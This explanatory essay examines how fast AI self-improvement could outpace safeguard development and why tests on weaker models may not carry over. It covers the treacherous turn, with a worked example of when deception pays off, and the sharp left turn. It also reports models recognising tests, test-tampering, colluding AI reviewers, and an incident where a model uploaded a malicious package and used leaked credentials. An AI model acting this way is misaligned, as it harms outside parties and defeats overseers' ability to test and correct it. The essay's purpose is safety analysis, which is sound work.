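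Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, in seconds, but changing the scaffold alone would soon bring little further improvement. Better pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, takes months. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while automation shortened generation times, settle into a fast but steady exponential once they could get no shorter, and level off much later.

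This rules out infinite progress, which few researchers expected, but progress could still be too fast to manage. Growth can outrun any exponential even when the generation time is fixed. Ord also points out that a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. Whether precautions are ready in time depends on how the generation time compares with the time people need to get a safeguard working.

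### An illustration with a six-month safeguard cycle

The figures here are invented, to show how the two times interact. Suppose that each generation of AI doubles capability. The first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the generations last 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on. All of them fit within 24 months. (The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a similar series for computing speeds in 1985, with a first doubling of two years and a limit of four.)

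A safety team needs six months to design, test and revise one safeguard. It can do this twice in the first generation, once in the second and not at all in the third. The team keeps up for the first 18 of the 24 months, then falls behind because each generation now lasts less than six months, even though the team works as well as before.

AI could also speed up the team's work. Suppose four of the six months go to tasks such as writing code and running tests, which speed up at the same rate as research, while the work in the other two months takes as long as before.

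| Generation | Length in months | Cycles, if each takes 6 months | Length of a partly accelerated cycle | Partly accelerated cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 12 | 2 | 4 + 2 = 6 months | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 months | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 0 | 1 + 2 = 3 months | 1 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 months | 0 |

The help from AI gains the team one generation, or three months. The team still runs out of time because two months of each cycle don't get any shorter. If the whole cycle sped up as much as the research does, two cycles would fit into every generation, however short. At least in this example, the team could also keep up if no generation could be shorter than three months and research stayed at four times its original speed. It could then complete one cycle per generation, with no time to spare, for as long as the process lasted.

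Human thinking and institutional procedures are part of the work that stays slow. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that speeding up technology but not people has the same effect as slowing people down. They imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if those involved had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

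Fixed schedules cause similar delays. The US Food and Drug Administration has to give at least 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings, which may help explain why it held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. A company could drop a rule like this in an emergency, but outside review of a safeguard would still take time. A reviewer in a hurry is also more likely to miss something.

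The illustration makes the team's task harder by requiring a new safeguard for every generation. If one safeguard worked for four generations, the team would have until the fourth had finished to prepare the next. But the task is also made easier, because one cycle of testing and revision is taken to be enough to get a safeguard right.

### The case for gradual change

Many writers doubt that a sudden intelligence explosion will happen. The economist Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, wrote that he had never seen one choice of architecture do hugely better than other reasonable choices. He thought that getting many details right mattered far more for most large systems. He argued that a project that hoped to become much better at learning would have to become much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which is very hard for a small team. Center on Long-Term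 Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), which argues for a gradual takeoff, quotes Hanson with approval. It adds J. Storrs Hall's argument that an AI would have to outpace the entire world economy to improve itself into a world power, so it would do better to specialise and sell its services, as most people do.

Hanson was arguing against the idea that a small team could suddenly leave everyone else behind, but today's leading projects are large. According to Chan and colleagues, AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, and a workforce of millions of AI copies could work on hundreds of kinds of learning at once. An intelligence explosion could also happen without one project pulling ahead. If three companies accelerate together, none of them leaves everyone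 else behind, but each company's safety team has no more time than if its company had accelerated alone. Hanson therefore gives a good reason to doubt that one project will take over, but a weaker reason to expect progress to stay slow.

He also made a more direct argument about speed. For decades, computers made engineers more productive without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, because the design work kept getting harder. In its essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk asks why AI should be different, since the world economy also feeds on its own growth and has never exploded in this way. Chan and colleagues answer that better chips help with only part of chip design, whereas AI systems may take over nearly all the work of designing AI. This is a fair reply if automation goes that far, but Hanson's comparison holds up much better if people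 remain necessary for even a modest share of the work.

The essay offers another reason for doubt. Engineers are now improving machines much less intelligent than themselves, which ought to be easier than improving something as intelligent as the improver. If so, progress should be fastest before AIs take over the work. But the essay also notes that digital minds have two strong advantages, speed and ease of copying. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster than a person might do the work of 10,000 engineers. Hanson expected faster minds to produce a one-time jump in economic output, but no lasting increase in its growth rate. Even so, a single jump could overwhelm a safety team, as Ord's tenfold speed-up shows.

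In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in economic terms that change would be gradual. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and he expected it to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why. Whenever people can build something impressive, they could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would have been useful too. British GDP follows a smooth exponential curve, with hardly any break even at the Industrial Revolution.

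A four-year doubling of output would mean growth of about 19% a year, compared with less than 3% today. Governments would almost certainly notice and would have some time to respond before the next stage. But AI could improve very quickly inside a few laboratories before GDP changed much, because a company can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model works, while hospitals and factories might take years to adopt it. Smooth progress can also be fast. In the illustration above, each generation is only twice as capable as the last, but the safety team still runs out of time.

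Physical experiments may slow an intelligence explosion more dependably. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) models an agent that makes discoveries by testing hypotheses. The agent's intelligence is the probability that it goes straight to the best available hypothesis instead of picking one at random. Each test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is.

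Suppose that one hypothesis in ten is worth testing. A perfect agent always chooses a good one. An agent that identifies the best hypothesis only a tenth of the time will choose a good one 19% of the time, including lucky guesses, so the perfect agent is just over five times as fast. As good hypotheses become rarer, its advantage rises towards a limit of ten, the ratio of the two agents' intelligence. In Luuk's simulations, even the perfect agent took 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster.

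The ceiling of ten comes from the number Luuk chose for the weaker agent. If an ordinary scientist picked the best hypothesis only one time in a thousand, the ceiling would be a thousand. The agent also tests its hypotheses one after another, so a laboratory that ran many experiments in parallel could go faster than the model allows. The argument still supports the more modest but useful claim that an AI that needs the result of a two-year experiment has to wait two years for it.

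Luuk accepts that this protection is much weaker in purely digital work, where tests can run at computer speed. Most AI research is digital, so slow experiments probably wouldn't stop software from improving rapidly. They might delay some of what a superintelligence could do, such as developing a weapon that requires laboratory work. That delay would give people more time only if the system couldn't do irreversible harm in the meantime through computers alone.

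Builders can introduce delays of their own. When Luuk added mandatory approvals to the digital simulation, a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The approvals slowed the more intelligent agent proportionally more because it had wasted little time on bad hypotheses. A company could set up such approvals before a takeoff, while it still had time to test them, but competition would give it a reason to remove them.

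### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether AI's contribution to AI research could already keep progress accelerating. They trace each feedback loop as a chain of elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its overall strength. In an invented example, suppose that making AI systems 1% better raises research output by 0.5%, and that 1% more research output makes the next systems 0.6% better. An initial 1% improvement then leads to a further improvement of 0.3%, then one of less than 0.1%, and the effect dies away.

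Their rough calculation suggests that today's loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger. This is compatible with an r above 1, because Ho and Whitfill's estimates are about what would happen after AI systems had taken over all the research, and people still do an important part of it. Chan and colleagues think that full automation within the next few years is a serious possibility. Builders have the time before full automation as well as whatever time the explosion would leave them, but safeguards that take years to develop will probably have to be developed before full automation.

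The builders may not be able to tell when their time for precautions is running out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a measure, similar to an epidemic's reproduction number, that compares the strength of the feedback from self-improvement with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In this model, improvements can start to compound from one development cycle to the next before anyone sees progress accelerate. Ord adds that very small differences near such a threshold lead to very different outcomes, while the available measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy.

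## Why might a safeguard that works on a weaker system fail on a stronger one?

A safety team that keeps pace with every generation of AI can still fail, because tests on one model are only indirect evidence about the next. This matters most on the first critical try, when nobody could undo a failure.

The best-known version of this argument is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.) Yudkowsky wrote that developers can learn a great deal from systems too weak to kill them, but if a stronger one kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from the mistake. One of his examples of a system that dangerous is an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks.

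Yudkowsky expects that people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He doesn't demand perfection, and would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He worries that people will have only one try and a deadline. He guesses that two years after one developer can destroy the world, five more will be able to.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is, in a sense, making a first critical try, because if the water were poisoned they would die and couldn't learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because the water is very unlikely to be poisoned. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to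 the real ones. Much therefore depends on whether AI developers can do the same.

According to Carlsmith, the first critical try comes when AIs gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. People are safe from a takeover until then, whatever the AIs want, but afterwards their safety depends on what the AIs choose to do.

This advantage might belong to one AI agent or to several. Even if no single agent could take over, the agent that runs a company's network and the agent that monitors it might do so together. Many agents might also disempower people without coordinating, if each seized some power within a few days of the others. If they acted six months apart, people would have more time to deal with each one. Carlsmith thinks people might prevent any single agent from gaining the advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong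 enough to stop it. But much of that strength would probably come from other AIs, so it is harder to prevent a group from gaining the advantage. The first critical try may therefore not coincide with a launch, and the builders may not know they are making it.

In *Irretrievability* (2026), Yudkowsky argues that builders can learn something from weaker systems, but perhaps not enough. When NASA launched the Mars Observer in 1992, it had experience from earlier probes and understood the relevant physics extremely well. It lost contact with the probe 330 days into the flight, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked through a valve, collected in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted, under conditions that no test on Earth had reproduced.

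Commenters on *Irretrievability* replied that the disagreement is then about how much of what people learn from weak systems applies to strong ones, and that historical analogies can't settle that. One asked whether an AI attempting a takeover would also get only one try. Another noted that both sides in a war may have only one chance, and one of them often wins. Having only one try makes failure much more serious, but it doesn't by itself make failure likely. To think failure is likely, we also need a reason to expect a safeguard that passed its tests to stop working.

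### New abilities open new ways to fail

A safeguard can pass a test because the AI doesn't want to get around it or because the AI can't. The test result may look the same in both cases. Suppose a company runs a coding agent behind a firewall with an obscure flaw. The current model can't find the flaw, so it never gets out, but the next model finds it in an afternoon. The firewall hasn't changed, and the new model may be no more inclined to escape than the old one.

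In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that greater intelligence gives a system new options in the world and new ways of thinking, so a problem that developers have patched may return in another form. He also offers a rough argument that many problems will appear late. One of the problems is an AI behaving well to deceive its programmers. With no other information, one might guess that about half of the other problems appear after this one, in systems that may already be deceiving the people who study them.

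Developers could try to produce a stronger system's problems early, by recreating them in a weaker system in a laboratory. To rely on this, they would have to foresee every dangerous problem, reproduce it faithfully in the weaker system, and find a solution that also works on the stronger one.

The estimate of half comes from ignorance rather than evidence. Paul Christiano makes a better objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). If developers fail to solve deception, he says, they are doomed regardless of the other problems on the list, and if they solve it, they can go on to study the others. The order in which the problems appear therefore doesn't much change the overall odds. This answers the counting argument only if developers have time to study those problems before their systems become dangerous.

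### Good behaviour while weak

An AI with unwanted aims might cooperate while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down or retrain it. Once it is strong enough to get its way, it might stop cooperating, even if its aims haven't changed. Bostrom called this possibility the treacherous turn.

Tests on a weaker model can miss misalignment that would lead a stronger one to rebel. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a misaligned AI values continued cooperation at 10, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed takeover at 0. It does better by cooperating as long as its chance of success is below 10%, so a model with a 1% chance would behave perfectly in every test. A successor with the same aims but a 30% chance would rebel, because a takeover attempt would be worth 30 to it, compared with 10 for cooperating. Watching the first model for longer wouldn't have helped, because a sincerely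 helpful model would have behaved in the same way. Training an AI to dislike gambles would raise the 10% threshold, but a strong enough system could still cross it.

In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky compares testing a safeguard on a weaker system to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The borrower is no cleverer the second time, but can tell that only the billion is worth stealing.

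Bostrom added that an AI's behaviour might improve steadily as it became more intelligent, because it would better understand what its overseers wanted to see. Developers who plotted safety against intelligence would find an encouraging trend, but they could not use it to predict how the system would behave after the turn.

To hide bad aims from its evaluators, an AI needs aims that extend beyond the current task, enough understanding of its situation to know that people are judging it, and enough self-control never to slip. Many failures are less sinister, such as a model learning to cheat on programming exercises by altering the tests instead of fixing the code. One commenter on *Irretrievability* argued that such a failure isn't existential, so it matters a great deal how likely a misaligned AI is to be a power-seeking schemer. The same discussion quotes the AI researcher Sam Marks, who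 expects that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to respond. Tests on successive models can show whether he is right.

Christiano also doubts that AIs will hide their abilities until they are ready to attack. Developers constantly train models to do impressive work, which selects against any model that holds back. By the time an AI can design molecular machines, developers will have seen earlier ones do something only slightly less impressive. This is a good reason to expect AIs to reveal their abilities, but it applies much less to their aims, because a model could do its best work and still conceal what it would do with more power. Christiano accepts this difficulty, writing that above some level of ability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would perform well in training because doing so preserves their influence.

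### Abilities may carry over better than aims

Safeguards could also fail without any earlier deception. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares imagines a company called OpenMind, which trains an AI in video games and simulations to pursue goals that its operators describe in English. To teach the AI to accept being shut down, the company trains it to let certain characters remove it from a game. The AI also learns not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. It answers moral questions well, and the company concludes that alignment was easy.

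Then the AI becomes good at subjects far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering. It reasons about these as well as it did about the games, but it no longer accepts being shut down. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly extend to new domains but its trained aims don't. He says that self-improvement could cause it but isn't necessary. Humans, for example, became far more capable than chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains.

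The argument depends on a difference between beliefs and aims. An AI with a false belief about how objects fall will make wrong predictions in games, in factories and on Mars, so training in any of these settings can correct the belief. Good reasoning also works in much the same way everywhere. But training can't correct an unwanted aim that produces the right behaviour throughout training. Accepting shutdown would also interfere with almost anything else the AI wanted, so Soares expects a capable AI to stop accepting it.

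Soares and Yudkowsky both rely on an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection made our ancestors enjoy sex because those who did left more descendants. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented contraception so they could enjoy sex without having children, rather than adopting reproduction as their goal.

Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy for training an AI, because people can deliberately shape the training. He prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite probably keep those traits across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans ran the breeding programme, it might break down only at abilities very far beyond those of current humans. That would be reassuring about the next few generations of AI, but much less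 so about a superintelligence.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes presents the optimistic view that an AI that really wants to be helpful will apply that aim to new situations, so its alignment could extend even further than its abilities. He also asks whether the aim would survive the AI's own learning. People have much the same brains as their ancestors of 100,000 years ago, but they have invented science and nuclear weapons by producing new ideas, rejecting bad ones and building on the rest. He thought the models available in early 2025 couldn't do this to any significant degree, because they had no good way to revise their permanent knowledge as they worked. An AI that could would keep changing its ideas and options, and nobody had yet seen whether trained aims would last through those changes.

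The weakness of the sharp left turn theory is that good behaviour before the turn is hardly evidence against it. Soares concedes that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, and says he doesn't find this convenient. He does name some evidence that would change his mind, including a better technical understanding of intelligence. But he may give almost no weight to a safety test that Christiano would find encouraging, so the two could see the same results for years without coming closer to agreement.

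### Answers that people can no longer check

Many safeguards rely on a person to approve what an AI proposes. This works well when the person understands the proposal at least as well as the AI does. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that it can't work for the tasks that matter most, because an AI is useful there only when it knows something its overseers don't. If people could work out every effect of its plan, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field. He compares the overseers to people in the thirteenth century studying the design of an air conditioner. They could examine every part without understanding why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on laws of physics they don't know.

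Training an AI on human ratings can make this worse, because raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring a confident explanation to a correct one. An AI that learns to earn high ratings will learn those mistakes. A weak AI may then give a few smooth but wrong answers, while a stronger one could exploit the same mistakes much more effectively.

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about checking and certainly too confident. He says that verifying a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research and development. A mathematician who could never have discovered a proof may be able to check it in a day, and an engineer can test a new battery without knowing how anyone thought of it.

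Christiano's point is strongest where success is clearly defined and testing is harmless. It's weaker for a plan to reorganise a country's electricity grid, because the effects depend on millions of people and may take years to appear. Alignment research includes both kinds of work. People can check whether a new monitoring program catches a set of known attacks, but it's harder to check whether it would catch an attack nobody has imagined.

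Another AI could help with the checking, but if the reviewer and the designer are both misaligned, they might cooperate. Carlsmith describes this danger in his case of several agents with a joint advantage. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting how the AIs communicate, though the OpenAI agents that built their own message board show that isolation can fail. The reviewer also has to explain its findings to a person. Byrnes worries that the AI's values would affect which facts it mentioned and which comparisons it drew, even if the person made the final decision.

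### Practising in small steps

Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but his main reply to all of these problems is that developers can still learn through trial and error beforehand. They can keep training and testing as ability increases, so each system gives them practice for one that is only slightly stronger. He says nobody plans to train a weak AI, stop, and then release a vastly stronger one with the same safeguards.

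He also expects AIs to become useful for safety work before they become catastrophically dangerous. Even an AI with a limited ability to suggest and criticise ideas can speed up alignment research a little. By the time AIs can double the pace of AI research overall, he thinks they will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a strategy that relies on this kind of correction. It argues that even if developers can't solve alignment, they can find ways to catch and fix misalignment in early AGI systems. Like the bumpers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter, safeguards would let developers change course after building a misaligned model. This could work well as long as each new model is weak enough for the safeguards to hold.

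An invented example shows how much the size of each step in ability matters. Suppose 20 new problems lie between today's models and the first system that could do irreversible harm, and they appear at evenly spaced levels of ability. Existing safeguards have a 90% chance of holding up against each problem the first time it appears, and developers can permanently fix any failure that happens before they reach that system.

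If developers take 20 equal steps, 19 of the problems appear in weaker systems, so only one is new at the critical try and the chance of success is 90%. If they take two steps, 10 problems are new at the critical try, and the chance that the safeguards handle them all is 0.9 to the 10th power, or about 35%. If they take a single step, all 20 are new and the chance is about 12%. The problems are equally hard in each case, but larger steps leave more of them for the critical try, when the safeguards must not fail.

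Assuming the problems are evenly spaced favours Christiano. If half of them appear only when a system can defeat its builders, as Yudkowsky thinks some will, then even tiny steps leave 10 problems for the critical try and the chance falls back to 35%. Small steps help with problems that appear gradually, but they help much less with a treacherous turn unless earlier AIs have given themselves away.

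A fast takeoff widens the capability gap between the systems a team can test, even when models improve smoothly. If each generation doubles capability and lasts three months, a team with a six-month safeguard cycle can test only every second generation, so each system it tests is four times as capable as the last. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Irretrievability* about the German invasion of France in 1940. The German battalions crossed the border one after another, but after the first came through the Ardennes forest, France had no time to rebuild the Maginot Line, the fortifications it had begun eleven years earlier, before the next arrived.

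He also expects several safeguards to fail at about the same time after a sharp gain in ability. Developers used to repairing one fault at a time might then face ten, and each repair could interfere with the others.

People disagree about whether the steps will stay small. One commenter on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* argued that if each model is only about 10% more capable than the last, the techniques that work on one will probably work on the next. He expected fairly smooth progress because better performance requires so much more computing power, though he thought that AI improving itself could upset this. Byrnes answered that humanity's abilities grew enormously without any increase in the brain's computing power. An AI that could learn in the same open-ended way might make a large leap without more hardware. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano’s disagreements with Yudkowsky*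 added that gradual, predictable improvement could still be followed by a jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it.

Christiano rejects Yudkowsky's expectation of sharp jumps, but he still thinks AI will probably take years rather than decades to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable, and he sees a real chance that it will take months. He also thinks that no current alignment plan is very likely to work without a lot of revision. If the problem is severe and emerges quickly, he writes, it would be better to have a clearer plan well in advance. His reply is therefore an argument for using the time before a takeoff, and it becomes weaker as the time between successive systems gets shorter.

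Christiano adds that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment. Designers have to find out why an aircraft won't fly before they can sell it, but an AI with a hidden flaw may still sell well. Developers could therefore fail to learn from small steps even when they have every opportunity to do so.

### Fermi's pile and Castle Bravo

Nuclear physics has one case where people extrapolated successfully from weaker systems to a stronger one, and another where they got it badly wrong.

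On 2 December 1942, a team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium under the stands of a sports field in Chicago. In a chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons that can split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1.

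Fermi's team had already built about 30 smaller piles, none large enough to sustain a reaction. The physicists could calculate k for a very large pile of the same material by measuring how the number of neutrons fell with distance from a source. The first result, in 1941, was about 0.87, so no pile of that material could sustain a reaction at any size. Purer graphite and uranium later raised k above 1.

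They also took measurements as they built the final pile, plotting a quantity that would reach zero at the critical size. From the plot, they estimated that the pile would become critical at about 56 layers. They stopped at 57, with cadmium rods in place to absorb neutrons. On the day of the test, a colleague withdrew the last rod a little at a time. Before each move, Fermi calculated where the neutron count would level off, and afterward he compared his prediction with the counters.

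He could also rely on the reaction growing slowly. Most neutrons in such a pile appear at the moment of fission and cause the next fission about a thousandth of a second later. But about 0.65% come from the decay of fission products, after an average delay of roughly 13 seconds. Physicists had discovered these delayed neutrons in 1939. They raise the average time between generations from 0.001 to about 0.086 seconds, because 0.65% of 13 seconds is 0.085 seconds.

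When k is only slightly above 1, the time that the reaction takes to double is approximately:

*doubling time = 0.69 × average generation time / (k − 1)*

Fermi's pile reached a k of about 1.0006 and a power of about half a watt. The table compares its growth from that power with the growth if every neutron had appeared immediately.

| | With delayed neutrons | Without delayed neutrons |
| --- | --- | --- |
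| Average generation time | 0.086 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| Doubling time at k = 1.0006 | About 100 seconds | About 1.2 seconds |
| Power after another 30 seconds | About 0.6 watts | About 33 million watts |

The first doubling time is close to the two minutes that Fermi's team observed. A person can push in a control rod within two minutes but has little hope of steering a reaction that doubles every 1.2 seconds. (A real pile would have overheated and changed its behaviour well before the half minute was up.)

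The delay protected Fermi only because he kept k so close to 1. At 1.0006, the prompt neutrons, which appear immediately, couldn't sustain the reaction alone, so its growth depended on the delayed ones. If k had been 1.01, less than 1% higher, the prompt neutrons would have been enough, and the reaction would have doubled about every 0.2 seconds, roughly 500 times faster than it did.

Twelve years later, American physicists made a much worse prediction. Michael Nielsen tells the story in *Which Future?* (2026), a talk about the risks of superintelligence and other powerful technologies. The designers of Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954, expected it to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. The fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation and caused a disputed number of deaths.

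The bomb contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, a fuel for fusion, and lithium-7 to remain inert. Slow neutrons have little effect on lithium-7, but the fast neutrons from fusion broke it apart, which also produced tritium. The main earlier test, a large thermonuclear device that the United States fired in 1952, couldn't have revealed this because its fusion fuel was liquid deuterium, with no lithium-7.

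Fermi's extrapolation was sound because the small piles contained the same materials as the large one and worked in the same way, except that a larger pile lost a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface. He could measure k, the quantity that mattered, at every stage, and he approached the threshold in steps small enough to expose an error. Castle Bravo added a material that the earlier device had lacked and exposed it to conditions in which it behaved differently. The designers could have calculated the contribution of lithium-6 perfectly and still been wrong about the yield.

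A rehearsal isn't always necessary, though. Nielsen recalls that in 1946 physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. They correctly concluded that it couldn't. They had to rely on theory because a test would have risked the disaster itself. But the same kind of expertise later failed to predict the behaviour of lithium-7.

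AI development resembles Fermi's work when a company trains a slightly larger model by the same method and tests it at each stage. It looks more like Castle Bravo when a new training method, or access to a new kind of tool, activates something that researchers had no reason to look for in earlier tests. But researchers cannot use a single measurement like k to determine how close a model is to being able to do irreversible harm, and they have no theory for identifying which other quantities they have left out.

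The nuclear cases also have no counterpart to the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak so that it can become stronger. Uranium doesn't adjust its behavior to what the experimenter wants to see, so Fermi didn't have to consider this possibility when he tested a small pile. An AI that does could pass a long series of careful tests without being safe.

AI developers have some advantages over Fermi's team, which had to stack tons of graphite by hand to test each new arrangement. The developers can experiment on copies of a model and may be able to use weaker AIs to study stronger ones.

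The nearest equivalent to delayed neutrons in AI is the slow part of the research loop, such as a training run that takes months or a decision that waits for a person. These delays give developers time to react, but unlike the delay in neutrons, they aren't fixed by nature, and competition or automated research could shorten them. Developers would then have to control a faster process without counters like Fermi's to show when it had become self-sustaining.

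## What have tests on successive generations of AI models shown?

AI developers have no measurement like Fermi's k, so they usually judge a new model by comparing its test results with the previous model's. Newer models mostly score better on safety tests, and automated researchers can now reduce many of the faults that people know how to measure. But developers have missed serious faults before release, and models are getting better at recognising tests and at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read.

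All of this evidence comes from models whose failures people could still correct. It can show whether a safeguard that works on one intermediate system also works on the next, which matters for Christiano's plan of practising in small steps, but not what would happen on the first critical try, when people couldn't correct a failure.

### Better scores, and a fault that the audits missed

Anthropic puts each new Claude model through an automated behavioural audit, which scores the model's behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety published in July, called Opus 5 the most aligned model to date on this audit. In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced that the next model had done even better.

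According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards used in Anthropic's products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. So even when a new model behaves better on average, developers can't assume that it has kept the previous model's good behaviour in every area.

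The audits also missed a more serious problem. On 30 July, six days after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to find secret information in a fictional target's systems. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left them connected.

Anthropic later published a fuller assessment covering four incidents, each with a different model. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

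At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It has since withdrawn that explanation. Its researchers edited the evidence in front of Mythos 5 and restarted it from various points in the incident. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed individual pieces of evidence to other copies of Mythos 5 without the preceding context, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

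Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and that it had been reckless about the harm it might do. The investigators found no aims beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything, so this was not a treacherous turn. But the company admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested the model on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A model can do well in thousands of test scenarios and still have a fault that appears only in an untested one.

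Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and tested other models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning also generally declined across Anthropic's released models, as measured by a separate test kept out of training. The researchers found no single cause of the fault, but adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it.

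This is roughly the trial and error Christiano hopes for, but a 30% rate is still high, and the original failure harmed people outside the company.

Detection was also slow. The earliest of the four incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This found no other cases of similar severity. In the time it took to notice the failure, Anthropic produced several new models, including Opus 5, which it had released by August.

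### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may mention this in its output or reasoning, or researchers may find signs of it only in the model's internal activity. If a model behaves differently when it expects to be tested, its test results give developers a misleading picture of how it will behave in use.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) compiled figures from Anthropic's recent system cards. The figures give the percentage of audit transcripts in which a model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice.

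| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

For these figures, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the investigator found no sign of evaluation awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence was weak or that the awareness had no apparent connection to what the model did. The percentages count only scores of 6 or more, which require a link to a concrete choice. The rise to 43% is more noteworthy than the differences among the first three models, because those differences are small and the method depends on one AI system interpreting another.

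An invented example shows why this trend could mislead developers. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it recognises as tests and 10% of all others. If it recognises 30% of its tests, its developers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 7.3%. If a later version recognises 90%, they will measure 1.9%. The later version appears much safer, though its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

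Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have behaved better if they had thought the victims were real. But Mythos 5 kept insisting that the real internet was a simulation, so a model willing to do harm in simulations could also do real harm if it makes the same mistake.

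Cheema therefore criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its models are aware of a test without estimating how much this changes their behaviour, or in which direction. The aim should be what cheema calls evaluation invariance, meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. It wouldn't matter how many tests such a model recognised. Anthropic already asks for this invariance in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how it wants Claude to behave.

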